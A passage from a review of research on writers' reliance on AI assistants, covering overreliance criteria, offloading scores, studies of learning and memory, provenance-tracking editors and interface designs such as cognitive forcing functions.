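A cut-off could still give a useful warning within one class if someone tested the students' understanding and found that those who score above 0.5 usually can't explain their own essays. The score would then help to predict harm, but the evidence of harm would come from the test.

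### Welzel and Vincent's three conditions

Welzel and Vincent say that adoption becomes a concern when the writer doesn't know how much the AI has shaped the text, when adoption goes against the purpose of the task, or when the text misrepresents the writer's views. They don't claim the list is complete. They also don't claim that any of their 47 participants overrelied on the AI, since they didn't measure learning, correctness or the quality of the writing.

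Each condition needs its own evidence. To test awareness, a researcher can compare the writer's account with the session record. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, collected both from undergraduates who were free to use ChatGPT for an essay. The logs show that 29% had it draft text, but only 17% reported this a week later. Some may have forgotten or not wanted to admit it, so the gap doesn't reliably measure unawareness. To test the second condition, someone has to define the task's purpose and check whether the writer achieved it. The third requires a separate record of the writer's views, preferably made before the AI helped, because an assistant can change opinions as well as texts.

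Unlike the other criteria, unawareness isn't obviously a harm. A person who uses the phrase "admirable loyalty" in a note to a friend, without noticing that it came from the AI, has lost nothing. Awareness doesn't excuse much either, since a student who knowingly hands in an AI's essay has still defeated the purpose of the assignment. Unawareness matters mainly because writers can't correct an influence they haven't noticed, so it works better as a warning sign than as a test of overreliance.

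The three conditions also don't clearly cover a writer who sincerely believes a false claim that came from the AI, although Welzel and Vincent say future studies should measure correctness. The conditions don't cover harm to other people either. *PAUSE* (2026), a paper on handing mental work to AI, argues that once any message could plausibly be AI-written, everyone's personal writing becomes a weaker sign of authenticity. No single writer causes that, and it could happen even if every text were accurate and every writer fully aware.

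### An essay, an email and an application letter

Whether a student essay meets the second condition depends on why the teacher assigned it. Sarah Madsen Hardy and colleagues studied writing classes at Boston University in which students could submit up to 50% AI text if they marked it in blue. Petrova (2026), in *Given permission to use AI, most college students show surprising restraint*, reports that only 8.2% of the words in 50 students' essays were blue, and that more than half of the students included no verbatim AI text. The students had volunteered their essays, so the heaviest AI users may not have taken part.

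The rules allowed blue text, and learning to use the tool was part of the course, so pasting a phrase did little to defeat the course's purpose. But the native English speakers also often had ChatGPT summarise academic sources. In a course on research writing, skipping the reading could harm a student's learning more than borrowing a sentence, and the amount of blue text wouldn't show who had skipped it.

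A routine business email is the easiest case. If a customer asks when an order will arrive, the sender can adopt every word of the AI's reply and still do what the task requires, because the reply hardly depends on the sender's views. Adoption can still go wrong if the reply promises delivery by Friday when the sender never meant to, or if the sender doesn't understand what they have sent. The experiment in *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026) included a test of this understanding. After people had written an email about a problem at work, some of them with AI, the researchers took the assistant away and asked everyone to explain the root cause to a boss who hadn't read the email yet. Someone who can't do this has relied on the AI to understand the problem as well as to write the email.

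Suppose a nurse who speaks English as a second language uses an AI assistant to correct the grammar in a cover letter for a hospital job. The letter is meant to describe the nurse's experience, and the corrections make that description clearer. If the same person applied for a copywriting job, the employer might treat the letter as a writing sample, and the same corrections would hide how well the applicant writes.

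The third condition is a risk in both applications. An assistant asked to make the letter more persuasive might turn "I helped to train new staff" into "I led staff training", and a writer who is less fluent in English could miss the difference. To catch this, someone has to compare the letter with what the nurse actually did, not just with the assistant's draft.

The evidence is mixed on whether second-language writers borrow more from AI than native speakers do. In the Boston classes, students of English as a foreign language put fewer AI passages in their essays than native speakers did and were about twice as likely to ask for revisions to their own prose. But they made up only about a quarter of the 50 students, and in Agarwal and colleagues' experiment with inline suggestions, Indian participants took more text from the AI than Americans did.

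### The case for adoption

Welzel and Vincent accept that a text may be better because it resembles a good AI suggestion. Of the 37 participants who said they had used their suggestion, 26 described it as helpful. That is only the participants' opinion, but Contractor and Reyes had a language model and people with postgraduate degrees grade essays without being told who had used AI. Students with access to AI wrote essays that scored 0.34 standard deviations higher in overall quality, and their essays were no more alike than those by students without access.

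Writing help also lets people get things they would otherwise struggle to get. Without the assistant, the nurse might send a weaker letter or have to pay someone to correct it, and could lose the job over grammar that has little to do with nursing. Advice to keep adoption low doesn't account for these consequences.

A manager who deliberately delegates the drafting of a notice to a colleague, then reads and signs it, hasn't overrelied on the colleague. It's hard to see why an AI draft should be different if the manager checks it just as carefully. The main reservation is that people who delegate writing may get worse at it, or never get good at it, and will find this out only when they have to write alone.

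People may also misjudge how much AI helps them. Contractor and Reyes asked students who had worked without AI how much it would have improved their score on a later test. On average they guessed 25.5 percentage points, but the estimated effect was 3.9. Students who had been allowed to use AI guessed 3.0.

### Counting the steps a tool saves

To judge delegation, a researcher needs to know what the person handed over, which the finished text often doesn't show. Padmakumar and colleagues propose an offloading score to measure this from a recording of the work. A language model turns the recorded keystrokes, clicks and screenshots into a list of steps and identifies the ones in which the person used AI. The score is the share of steps saved compared with a reconstruction of how an average person would have done the job alone.

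Suppose someone answers the question about Bob in six steps: they read the story, read the question, get a verdict and evidence from the AI, type an answer, have the AI tidy it, and submit it. Without AI, getting the verdict and evidence might take three steps (rereading the story, choosing details and settling on a verdict), and tidying might also take three (rereading the draft, fixing awkward sentences and checking the spelling). The other four steps stay the same, so the version without AI has 4 + 3 + 3 = 10 steps, and the score is (10 − 6)/10 = 0.4.

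The score is a fraction of steps. Padmakumar and colleagues describe it as the fraction of cognitive effort that a person offloads, but they acknowledge that steps may not capture unobservable effort.

The score also can't show when a tool adds work. The method replaces every assisted step with at least one unassisted step, so the version without AI is never shorter and the score never falls below zero. But Contractor and Reyes cite a study by Becker and colleagues in which AI tools made experienced programmers 19% slower, although the programmers believed the tools had made them about 20% faster.

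### Forty programmers under time pressure

Padmakumar and colleagues tested the score on 40 freelance programmers, who each built a small web application, such as a timer for work breaks or a recipe finder. They could use any AI tools. Half had one hour and half had four. Earlier research had found that people rely on tools more when they are short of time, so a valid measure of reliance should be higher in the one-hour group.

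People given one hour had a higher average offloading score than people given four (0.451 compared with 0.308, p = 0.018). A larger share of their final code also came from AI (0.152 compared with 0.052), but this share varied so much between people that the difference wasn't significant (p = 0.072). The two groups rated mental demand almost the same.

This is decent evidence for the offloading score, but weaker evidence that it is a better measure than the share of AI code, since the two p-values aren't far apart. Padmakumar and colleagues also report that the time limit correlated at 0.37 with the offloading score and only 0.17 with the share of AI code. The 0.17 is inconsistent with their own test, because a p-value of 0.072 with 40 people implies a correlation of nearly 0.3.

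Both groups averaged about the same number of AI-assisted steps (17 and 18), but the one-hour group did less work alone and seems to have given the AI larger tasks. By a rough calculation, each assisted step replaced about eight unassisted ones in the one-hour group and about five in the four-hour group. The one-hour group also reused the AI's output directly in 25.6% of the interactions the researchers labelled, compared with 11.9% for the four-hour group.

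All of this work was on programming. A test on writing would need to assign people at random to a condition known to change reliance, such as a tight deadline. It would also need recordings of people doing the same writing task without AI, to check whether the reconstructed steps resemble what real writers do. Writers do much of the work of an essay without typing, so the researchers might have to ask people to think aloud or question them afterwards. Someone like the nurse might need far more steps than average to write the letter alone, so the standard score would understate how much work the assistant saved.

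### Heavy users who understood their code

Even a perfect measure of reliance wouldn't show how much reliance is too much. Padmakumar and colleagues therefore pair the score with an outcome, in this case whether people understood the code they submitted. Each programmer answered ten questions about their own application, such as how it stored the user's past sessions. A language model checked the answers against the code and marked each one from 0 (incorrect) to 1 (fully correct). The researchers treated an average below 0.33, the mark for a partially correct answer, as too little understanding.

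Across all 40 programmers, those with higher offloading scores understood their code slightly less well, but the correlation was only −0.145, which could easily be chance in a group that small. It strengthened to −0.440 when Padmakumar and colleagues left out a cluster of 11 people who had relied on AI fairly heavily and still understood their code. Removing people who don't fit a pattern is bound to strengthen it, so the cut-off for overreliance drawn from the remaining programmers needs testing on new programmers.

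Five of the 11 people who were exceptions to the trend said they had used AI for features they didn't know how to build. One said in an interview that they had planned the work back and forth with the model and hadn't wanted to limit themselves to one line of thinking. Padmakumar and colleagues conclude that these people were using the tool to learn, and that heavy reliance may be appropriate in that case. Some may also have been better programmers who could understand the AI's code at a glance, but the researchers didn't test what anyone knew beforehand.

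A teacher could pair the measures in the same way for an essay about Bob by asking the student to defend the essay's verdict against an objection it doesn't mention. A student who does this well has understood the argument, no matter how many steps the AI saved.

### Effort, recall and learning

Evidence that AI reduces the effort of writing is limited. According to Welzel and Vincent, frequent AI users in a 2025 survey of knowledge workers by Hao-Ping Lee and colleagues reported less mental effort and described a shift from "doing" the work to "overseeing" it. These are people's own impressions, and Welzel and Vincent found no reliable fall in workload in their own experiment.

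Results from a small pilot are consistent with their completion times. In *Effects of Varying LLM Access on Essay Writing Behavior*, Christenson, de Langis and colleagues (2026) had 24 students write a short essay. Students with no AI took 22.5 minutes on average, those with three prompts 27.8, and those with unlimited prompts 30.4. Each group had only eight students, so the differences may not replicate.

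*Your Brain on ChatGPT* (Kosmyna, Hauptmann and colleagues, 2025) provides the best-known evidence about recall. The researchers had 54 people write essays with ChatGPT, a search engine or no tools, in three sessions each, and recorded their brain activity with scalp sensors (EEG). The ChatGPT group had the weakest connectivity, meaning signals from different sensors were less closely linked. They also felt the least ownership of their essays and had trouble quoting from them minutes later. In a fourth session, 18 people switched conditions, and those who gave up ChatGPT still showed reduced connectivity. The researchers called these effects "cognitive debt".

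Welzel and Vincent describe *Your Brain on ChatGPT* as a large-scale study, but it had only 18 people per group. Stanković, Hirche and colleagues (2026), in *Comment on: Your Brain on ChatGPT*, calculate that it needed about 159 participants to have a 95% chance of detecting a medium-sized effect. Many researchers accept an 80% chance, which requires fewer participants, but 54 is still few for the number of comparisons. Stanković and colleagues also point out that the preprint's results and discussion sections contradict each other on which group quoted more accurately in the fourth session.

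The brain recordings are hard to interpret. In *Does Using ChatGPT Change Your Brain Activity?*, Kosmyna told Scientific American that more connectivity isn't necessarily good or bad, since it can be a sign of deeper engagement or of inefficient thinking. According to the study's website, also titled *Your Brain on ChatGPT*, all the conclusions should be treated as preliminary.

The quoting result is easier to believe and less alarming, because people who didn't compose a sentence will find it harder to repeat but may still understand the argument. Stanković and colleagues note that the researchers asked participants about their arguments but didn't report the answers. They also note that the search-engine group quoted about as well as the group with no tools, which counts against the idea that any outside help builds up cognitive debt.

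Contractor and Reyes tested learning more directly. They gave 211 undergraduates 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic, such as carbon capture, and write an essay about it. Half of the sessions allowed AI. Everyone then took a test, and about a week later took another test and wrote another essay, all without AI.

Students who had been allowed AI scored 7.2 percentage points higher on the first test than the others, who averaged 56.3%. Part of that gain may come from cheating, since leaving out the students who admitted breaking the rules cuts the effect from 0.28 standard deviations to 0.15. In the second session, nobody broke the rules and the AI group was still 3.9 points ahead, though the p-value was 0.068.

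How students used the AI seems to have mattered a lot. Most of the users (61%) had it explain things or otherwise worked alongside it, and they still did somewhat better than the no-AI group a week later. Another 9% had it do the work for them. Their first essays scored 1.5 standard deviations above those of the no-AI group, but the essays they wrote alone a week later scored slightly below. A teacher who saw only the first essays would have thought these students were the best in the class. However, this group was only about seven people, and they chose to use the AI this way, so they may have differed from the others to begin with.

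Not every experiment finds a benefit. *When disclosure rules are not enough* (2026) describes a randomised study by Barcaui in which students with unrestricted access to ChatGPT did worse on a test 45 days later than students who used traditional study methods. The results may differ because Contractor and Reyes gave everyone the same 35 minutes, and most people used all of it, whereas students at home can use AI to finish early. Contractor and Reyes cite a study of Chinese secondary students by Strömberg and colleagues that fits this explanation. The exam losses among AI users were concentrated in those who finished their homework fastest, while those who spent as long on it as students without AI scored just as well.

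Experience may matter too. Contractor and Reyes cite work by Autor and colleagues on patent lawyers who used an AI drafting assistant. Senior lawyers did better afterwards when they worked without it, but junior lawyers, who presumably had the most to learn, did not.

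## Interfaces that show writers how much they have taken

Journals and courts sometimes ask people to declare which parts of a text came from AI, in some cases months after they wrote it. Writers who haven't kept a record have to rely on memory. In one experiment, people often misremembered which parts came from AI when asked a week later.

### What writers remember a week later

In *The AI Memory Gap*, Zindulka, Goller and colleagues (2026) gave 184 people eight problems each, such as how to reduce plastic waste in the ocean. For each problem, participants came up with five ideas of one to three keywords. They then wrote a sentence about each of the 40 ideas. They had a chatbot for half of the ideas and half of the sentences, in all four combinations. When participants had the chatbot, they could only paste its text and delete parts of it. The software blocked pasting the rest of the time,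 so the researchers knew where each idea and sentence had come from.

About a week later, participants saw their 40 sentences, without the original keywords, mixed with 20 they had never worked on. For each sentence they remembered working on, they said whether they had come up with the idea alone or with AI, and whether they had written the sentence alone or with AI. Only 18 of the 184 had guessed that the second session would test their memory of their earlier work.

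| Source of the idea | Source of the sentence | Right about the idea | Right about the sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person | Person | 92.4% | 91.5% |
| AI | Person | 37.7% | 79.0% |
| Person | AI | 64.0% | 80.0% |
| AI | AI | 79.3% | 89.2% |

Mixed work was the hardest to remember, especially when the AI supplied the idea and the person wrote the sentence. The odds of being right about whose idea it was (the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong) were then 0.6, 95% lower than the odds of about 12 for work done entirely alone. People were right less than half the time, which is worse than random guessing, because they tended to claim the AI's ideas as their own rather than just forgetting whose they were.

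One possible reason is that the source of a sentence affected people's answers about the idea nearly as much as the idea's real source did. They credited the AI with the idea about 38% of the time when only the idea was the AI's, and about 36% when only the sentence was. Some may have judged the idea by the sentence's style, which 58% of participants mentioned as a clue. Zindulka and colleagues argue that participants also relied on memory, because they identified the source of their sentences far more accurately than people in other studies identified AI-generated text. Either way, a writer rereading an old essay has the same difficulty, because its ideas appear only in sentences that the writer may have typed.

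People's confidence was almost the same whether they were right or wrong about where an idea came from. When they had written a sentence about an AI's idea, their average confidence about the idea's source was 80 out of 100, compared with 85 for work done entirely alone. At the end, they overestimated their overall accuracy by 12% for ideas and 6% for sentences.

Forty short ideas produced in one sitting are probably easier to mix up than the main argument of an essay. Still, the experiment supports the researchers' conclusion that disclosure rules shouldn't depend on memory alone.

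### An editor with live similarity bars

Welzel and Vincent built a web-based editor that shows writers their use of AI text while they can still change it. It works as follows:

1. The writer gets help from any chatbot, in any way they like.
2. They paste each AI output they consulted into the editor as a "snippet", which stays in a side panel.
3. They write their draft in the main window.
4. Bars in the side panel show how similar the draft is to the snippets, and move as the draft changes.
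5. The writer decides whether to keep, reword or remove anything. The editor never blocks a change.

Four university students tried it, each writing three paragraphs on a topic of their choice while thinking aloud. One saw a bar jump after pasting in some AI text and found this useful. Another tried to make the bars "go lower, like down, down". A third said, "I could rely more on it from what I'm seeing on the panel." The fourth was reassured that the bar for structure was lower than expected.

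Welzel and Vincent see the third student's reaction as a sign that the bars can help people adjust their AI use in either direction. But nobody had written about the same topics without AI, so the bars had no baseline. In the main experiment, the "structure" scores were close to zero even with AI help, while the meaning scores were high even without it. If the editor displays those scores unadjusted, the structure bar will look almost empty and the meaning bar mostly full, whatever the writer does. The student who felt reassured may have been responding to a quirk of the formula. A low bar also doesn't show that using more AI would be fine.

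One student already ran an AI detector on every finished paper and thought the live bars would save time. Welzel and Vincent conclude that students can use the feedback to reflect instead of treating it as policing, but this student seems to have valued it partly as a way to catch problems early. The editor is a poor substitute for a detector because it compares the draft only with saved snippets, whereas a detector estimates AI use from the finished prose, so a student with low bars could still be accused of using AI.

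### Displays that record where the text came from

Other tools record provenance, meaning which parts of the text came from the writer and which from the assistant. *The HaLLMark Effect* (Hoque, Shelton and colleagues, 2023) describes HaLLMark, an editor with GPT-4 beside it. HaLLMark saves every prompt and response, and labels each prompt as a request for new text or for edits. AI text turns orange when the writer pastes it in. A pie chart shows the AI's share of the document, and a timeline shows when the writer typed and when they asked for help. Clicking a marked passage brings up the prompt behind it.

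If the writer rewords part of an orange passage, that part loses its colour and counts as the writer's own. Writers can mark text green to show that the AI influenced it, but the software doesn't do this for them. The researchers tried automatic methods of detecting influence and found them too unreliable.

Thirteen published creative writers each spent 20 minutes on a story with HaLLMark and 20 minutes on another with a plain chatbot and editor. The AI-written share averaged 13.66% without HaLLMark and 3.48% with it. Writers marked another 2.99% as AI-influenced. They made about as many requests with HaLLMark (roughly nine, compared with eight), so they may have used less of what they received or reworded more of it. One writer said the highlighting and pie chart had encouraged them to modify the AI's text. Rewording removes text from the count, so the study can't show how much of the fall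 came from writers using fewer of the AI's ideas.

The writers were more comfortable publishing the story they wrote with HaLLMark under their own name than the story they wrote without it (4.92 out of 7 compared with 3.39), though this difference is uncertain because only 13 people took part. The difference was much larger when they rated whether the tool would help them explain their AI use to others (6.31 compared with 3.14).

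*DraftMarks* (Siddiqui, Nasseri and colleagues, 2026) is mainly for readers. It turns the log of a writing session into marks on the finished text that resemble traces on paper. Masking tape covers AI-generated passages, with several layers where the writer prompted repeatedly. A reader can peel back the top layer to see an earlier version. Eraser crumbs show where the writer revised heavily, and clicking on them reveals the prompt.

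When the researchers first interviewed 21 readers, teachers wanted detailed traces to help them assess learning, academic reviewers wanted very little about the process, and general readers wanted signs of effort and authenticity. DraftMarks therefore adjusts the display to the reader. In a test with 70 people, those who used it understood the writing process better than those who had the essay and the full chat history side by side. This comparison is fairly demanding because the chat history contains the prompts and responses, although readers have to work out which sentences they affected. The test doesn't show how people would write if they knew a teacher would see the display.

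*Humanly* describes a platform for writing under rules set by someone else, such as a teacher, who can turn AI off, allow only polishing or only chat, or allow both. Its log includes deletions, pastes and each time the writer leaves the page. The platform then produces a certificate with a replay of the session, the rules in force and statistics on who supplied the text. A digital signature lets a reader check whether anyone has altered the signed parts.

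Its designers asked separate groups of 30 people to set a task, write in the editor or review a certificate. Reviewers were the most positive, with average ratings of about 4.3 out of 5 for both usability and their overall view of it. Writers' ratings averaged 3.73 on questions about accountability, proof of authorship and anxiety, and some writers were uneasy about being recorded in such detail. The reviewers saw fixed screenshots, and their ratings measure how fair and trustworthy the evidence seemed, not whether they could judge a disputed text correctly.

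The platform can also flag typing that seems automated, in case a student has an AI agent operate the editor. In a small test, it flagged 17 of 20 sessions run by an agent and none of 17 sessions by people. This is encouraging, but the test was too small to rule out a substantial false-alarm rate. If the true rate were 16%, there would still be about a 5% chance of seeing no false alarms in 17 sessions, yet a class of 100 honest students would produce about 16.

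*Who Asked for This?* (Xiao, 2026) describes Reactant, a system that records each request a writer makes to an AI agent separately. It does this because a label of "human" or "AI" can't describe a sentence that someone drafted, an AI corrected and the person then shortened. The writer types an instruction, such as "shorten", beside the passage it concerns, and the agent carries it out. Reactant saves the instruction with the text before and after the change, and links changed words to the ones they replaced. If the agent corrects "recieved" to "received", the record links the new spelling to the writer's original word.

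Three of Xiao's colleagues used Reactant for four months. Among other things, they asked it questions about a document's history and turned frequent requests into reusable commands. This suggests that some people find such a record useful in daily work, but the trial didn't compare writing with and without it. If someone edits the file outside Reactant, the record shows that the text changed, but not whether the person typed the new words or pasted them from a chatbot.

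People who accept that a record is accurate may still disagree about what it means. In *Who Shaped What?*, Sahni, Dierk and colleagues (2026) had 20 people edit images with AI and mark their own contributions, then showed them a record of the session. The record reminded them of things they had forgotten, but didn't always change whom they credited. Similar histories could come from someone correcting the AI until it matched an idea they already had, or from someone exploring a direction the AI had suggested. The same could easily happen in writing. A writer who asked five times for a new verdict on Bob might have known what they wanted, or might have been waiting for the AI to produce something they liked.

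### When the score becomes a target

When a tool displays a score, people may try to improve the score instead of the writing. *Plotania* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found signs of this in a study of 20 hobbyist and emerging writers. The fiction-writing tool they used displays the human and AI shares of the text as the person works, for example 85% and 15%. The display made writers more aware of what the AI had contributed, but it also made them anxious, and they used the AI less. Some avoided its help to keep their scores favourable.

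Using less AI could help or harm the writer. A student might think harder about the subject, while someone writing in a second language might leave mistakes in a job application because accepting the corrections would raise the AI's share. That share would fall in both cases, and a strict limit would add to the pressure to lower it. Hoque and colleagues note that the Authors Guild's guidance limited AI-generated text to 5% without explaining how to measure it. A writer at 7% could get under that limit in HaLLMark by rewording a few sentences.

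Welzel and Vincent's bars have a similar weakness, because most of their scores depend mainly on wording. As the earlier example about Bob suggests, a student would get a lower bar by agreeing with the AI in different words than by quoting it and arguing back. The student could even ask a chatbot to do the paraphrasing and not save the result as a snippet, which would lower the bar even though the AI had written the whole passage.

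Saving more of a chatbot's response can also lower the overlap score, even when the draft and the borrowed text stay the same. Suppose the editor uses the same word-overlap formula as the experiment, and a draft has 100 distinct words, 20 of which come from one sentence in a chatbot's long answer. If the writer saves only that sentence as a snippet, the score is 20/100 = 0.20. If the writer saves the whole answer, which has 300 distinct words and shares only those 20 with the draft, the score is 20/(100 + 300 − 20) = 0.05.

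Writers may also forget to save a snippet, or not think of a quick question to a chatbot as something they "used". This is most likely when they take only an idea or a judgment from the chatbot, because they have no text to paste. Saving snippets during the work is still better than trying to remember them a week later, but an editor with its own assistant could save every response automatically. Such an editor would still miss AI text from another device, a gap that *Humanly* acknowledges in its certificates.

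### Reflection or proof

Welzel and Vincent anticipated some of these problems. They say that feedback like theirs shouldn't become a "compliance instrument" or imply that good writing means low similarity. They want to make people's choices visible, not to stop them from reusing AI text. That aim is sensible, but one of their four students was already pushing the bars down, even though no teacher was watching and a high score carried no penalty.

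Hoque and colleagues let writers edit HaLLMark's record of their AI use. They intend the tool to help writers check their own compliance and prepare disclosures, not to enforce rules, though they accept that publishers might impose it on writers for that purpose. They hope that more openness will reduce the stigma of using AI, but for now disclosure may count against writers. *Human-AI Interaction Traces as Blackout Poetry* (2026) cites evidence that readers often react badly to such disclosures, and that people who already dislike AI lose more trust. It recommends designing displays to emphasise the writer's creativity rather than to support auditing.

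These uses conflict. Writers who can correct the record or choose what to show can use it to reflect without much fear, but a suspicious teacher has less reason to believe it. A sealed record is better evidence in a dispute, but the software has to monitor people as they write to produce one. *Humanly* takes the second approach and recommends safeguards, including clear rules on consent, access, data retention, and appeals. It also says that nobody should treat a certificate as an automatic verdict. These safeguards depend on the school or publisher, since the software can't make a teacher read the replay before acting on the statistics.

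Highlighting borrowed passages would probably be better for private reflection than displaying a single score. One writer in the HaLLMark study was willing to share the timeline and highlighted text but not the summary statistics, for fear that readers would reduce the work to a number. Highlighting also gives the writer specific passages to reconsider. It would still miss a judgment that the writer took from the assistant and reworded, unless the writer marked it.

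### A trial of whether feedback changes the text

Welzel and Vincent describe their four-person trial as a "design provocation" and call for a controlled study. HaLLMark's comparison came closer to one, but it was small and measured AI use with the same count that the writers could see. To find out whether live feedback changes what people take from an AI, researchers could give everyone the same question and randomly assign them to one of four groups:

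- **No AI:** they write alone.
- **AI only:** they write with an assistant inside the editor.
- **AI and bars:** they have the same assistant and see live similarity bars.
- **AI and a reminder:** they have the same assistant and a note asking them to consider how much they are taking, but no bars.

The software would save every AI response and calculate the same scores for everyone, including people who couldn't see them. Comparing the group with bars to the group without them would show the effect of the bars, and the reminder group would show whether a simple prompt to reflect works as well. The group without AI would provide a baseline for measuring how much of the AI's influence the bars had removed.

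The score on the bars shouldn't be the main outcome, because writers could lower it by paraphrasing. Readers who don't know which group an essay came from could compare its verdict, evidence and order of points with the AI's suggestions. If word overlap fell but the shared ideas remained, people would mostly have learned from the bars to paraphrase. If both fell, the researchers would still need to check the quality of the essays and how well people could defend them, in case writers had rejected good help to improve their scores.

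The trial would need far more than four people. In the main experiment, seeing the AI's paragraph raised word overlap by 0.9 standard deviations. If it had a similar effect on ideas and the bars removed a third of that effect, the groups with and without the bars would differ by 0.3 standard deviations. Researchers would need about 175 people in each of those groups to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference.

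Researchers could also tell half of the people in each AI group that a teacher would see their similarity scores. If the bars reduced borrowed ideas when the scores were private but mainly encouraged paraphrasing when a teacher would see them, that would be a strong reason to keep the scores private. A week later, the researchers could ask everyone who had used the assistant to identify which ideas had come from it, and then to write another essay with the assistant but without the bars. The first task would test whether the bars had improved their memory, and the second whether any change in their writing lasted without them.

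## Changing the kind of help the assistant gives

Live similarity bars show writers what they have taken from an assistant. Designers can also change the help itself, for example by delaying it, leaving it unfinished or limiting it to one part of the task. Some of these changes reduce how much AI text people use or keep different writers' work more varied. Others mainly change how people feel about the result.

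### Making people think first

Cognitive forcing functions are features that push people to reason at the moment they make a decision, such as the checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" doctors use to interrupt a hasty first impression. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three of them with people receiving AI advice. The 199 participants looked at pictures of meals, chose the ingredient highest in carbohydrates, and picked a replacement. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. Some people had to click a button to see its advice, some had to answer first and could then change their answer, and some had to wait 30 seconds. Others saw the advice and an explanation immediately.

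When the AI chose the wrong ingredient, people who saw the advice immediately followed it 64% of the time, compared with 48% for people with a forcing function. Forcing functions also raised the share who chose the right ingredient from 8% to 27%. But people with no AI chose correctly 49% of the time on the same questions, so the forcing functions restored a little under half of the lost accuracy. They made no significant difference across all the questions. The averages imply that people with a forcing function did about five points worse when the AI was right, presumably because they rejected some good advice.

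People rated the systems with forcing functions as more complex (2.95 out of 5, compared with 2.64). They also trusted these systems slightly less and were slightly less keen to use them often, but neither difference was statistically significant.

### What has to change for an essay

Researchers can easily make a writer wait for help, ask for it or attempt an answer first. Measuring the outcome is harder, because an essay about Bob has no equivalent of a wrong ingredient to count. One solution is to have people write down a verdict and a reason before they see the AI's paragraph. This gives the writer a view to compare with the AI's, and gives the researcher a record of that view.

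*Who Thinks First?* (2026) develops this idea as "Engage-to-Unlock", in which access to the AI depends on how the writer engages with the task, not just on how much time has passed. The experiment compares it with a chatbot available from the start and with one that unlocks after a matched delay. Writers who have to think before getting help also get it later, so the matched-delay group is needed to separate the effect of thinking from the effect of waiting.

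Another approach is to question people after the AI has produced something. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, 214 people reviewed an AI's plan and draft for each of five writing tasks. Before giving a final judgement, one group had to identify an assumption behind a step in the plan. A second group had to say what would happen if the most important step changed or failed. A third group did both, and a fourth just clicked "Proceed".

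The people who looked for assumptions missed planted errors significantly less often than those who answered the what-if question, but not significantly less often than those who just clicked "Proceed". Looking for assumptions didn't significantly increase the workload. In separate interviews, people thought the what-if question was more helpful, so their preferences were a poor guide to which question worked better.

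A second analysis in the same paper, which adjusts for differences between people and tasks, ranks the four groups' accuracy in the opposite order. It also shows people doing better on the tasks with errors, whereas the raw figures show them doing worse. This reversal suggests that the statistical model may have been predicting wrong answers instead of right ones. If so, people who looked for assumptions were more accurate than those who just clicked "Proceed", but otherwise they were less accurate. In either case, the participants only judged drafts that the researchers had prepared, so the experiment doesn't show whether such questions change what people write.

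### Suggestions that writers have to rewrite

Zhou and Sterman (2024), in *Ai.llude*, deliberately made some of the help worse. Twenty-seven creative writers spent about an hour on a short story, using an editor with GPT-3.5 Turbo. They could request a fluent continuation or a string of four unrelated fragments, such as a plot event and a detail of the setting. The researchers had first tried removing the punctuation and capital letters as well, but people found the result too hard to read.

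Writers kept an average of 60% of the words in the fluent suggestions and 16% of the words in the fragments. They also made nearly twice as many edits to the fragments (795 insertions and deletions per suggestion, compared with 444). Part of the difference in words kept comes from the design, because each suggestion in the fragment condition contained four fragments of about equal length. Someone who copied one fragment word for word and deleted the rest would keep only about 25% of the suggestion. The 16% therefore doesn't show that people reworded most of what they used.

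The writers' comments suggest that fluent text got them past a sentence they were stuck on, while the fragments helped them compare directions for the plot. Some writers got an idea from a suggestion and then deleted all of it, so it left no trace in the wording, much like the outline in Welzel and Vincent's experiment.

Everyone in the *Ai.llude* study had both kinds of suggestion, so it can't show whether fragments lead to better or more varied stories. It also found only a weak, inconclusive link between the amount of AI text in a story and how much the writer felt it was their own.

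Other research also suggests that the form of help affects psychological ownership, the feeling that a text is one's own. *Interaction Techniques that Encourage Longer Prompts Can Improve Psychological Ownership* (2025) describes an earlier experiment in which suggestions of whole paragraphs reduced ownership more than suggestions of single sentences. In another experiment, people felt more ownership when they worked the AI's text into their own by hand than when the software inserted it. The same paper reports that encouraging longer prompts can also increase ownership. *AnchoredAI* (2025) reports a gain in ownership when the AI attaches comments to particular passages of the writer's text.

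Writers sometimes need other things more than greater ownership of their text. *Reactive Writers* cites evidence that more help from inline suggestions can improve quality and productivity, though writers may enjoy the process less. Someone answering routine emails might reasonably accept less enjoyment in return for those gains.

### One assistant or two

An assistant that only comments leaves all the writing to the person, but it can still make different people's ideas more alike. *Human Thinking under Plural LLM Assistance* reports an experiment in which 247 people wrote two short essays, one argumentative and one creative. Some worked alone, some had either Claude Opus 4.6 or GPT-5.2 comment on their writing, and others had both models at once, with different jobs. For an argumentative essay, one model raised counterarguments and the other checked logic and evidence. The assistants were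 instructed to offer suggestions, not solutions, in no more than 50 words at a time.

Essay quality rose by 0.33 points on a five-point scale with one assistant and by 0.23 with two, but the difference was not significant. GPT-5.2 graded the essays, so it may have favoured those that followed its own advice. Its rankings agreed fairly well with human raters' on a sample of 83 essays.

The researchers also extracted the main points of each essay and compared their embeddings across writers. The average similarity was 0.735 for people working alone, 0.748 with one assistant and 0.737 with two. The rise with one assistant was small but statistically significant (p = 0.033). The difference between one assistant and two was not (p = 0.065), so the paper's claim that two assistants preserved more diversity is promising but unproven. The study also changed the assistants' jobs along with their number,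 so a single assistant instructed to raise counterarguments and check evidence might do just as well.

People with two assistants felt overwhelmed or confused more often than people with one, and found the assistants less helpful. Yet they were more confident about writing alone in the future than people with one assistant, who were the least confident of the three groups. The study didn't measure how much of the assistants' wording people adopted.

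### Telling writers what the AI values

Gao and colleagues changed what people knew about the assistant but not the suggestions it gave. They put 15 questions from the World Values Survey, an international survey of people's beliefs, to GPT-4o and showed its answers in bar charts. One chart showed how the model rated the importance of family, friends, leisure, politics, work and religion. They then had 149 people from India and the United States each write two short texts with inline suggestions from GPT-4o, on subjects such as a favourite food or a request for leave.

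The researchers randomly assigned people to four groups. One saw no charts, and one saw the charts before writing. The other two first answered the same questions about their own values, then saw the AI's answers either alone or beside their own. The researchers expected the side-by-side comparison to reduce AI use the most.

The AI's share of the text dropped significantly only in the group that saw the charts without first answering the questions. It averaged 23.8% in that group, compared with 36.4% for people who saw no charts. The paper's headline figure, a 20% reduction, is a relative change averaged over all three groups that saw the charts, including the two without a significant drop.

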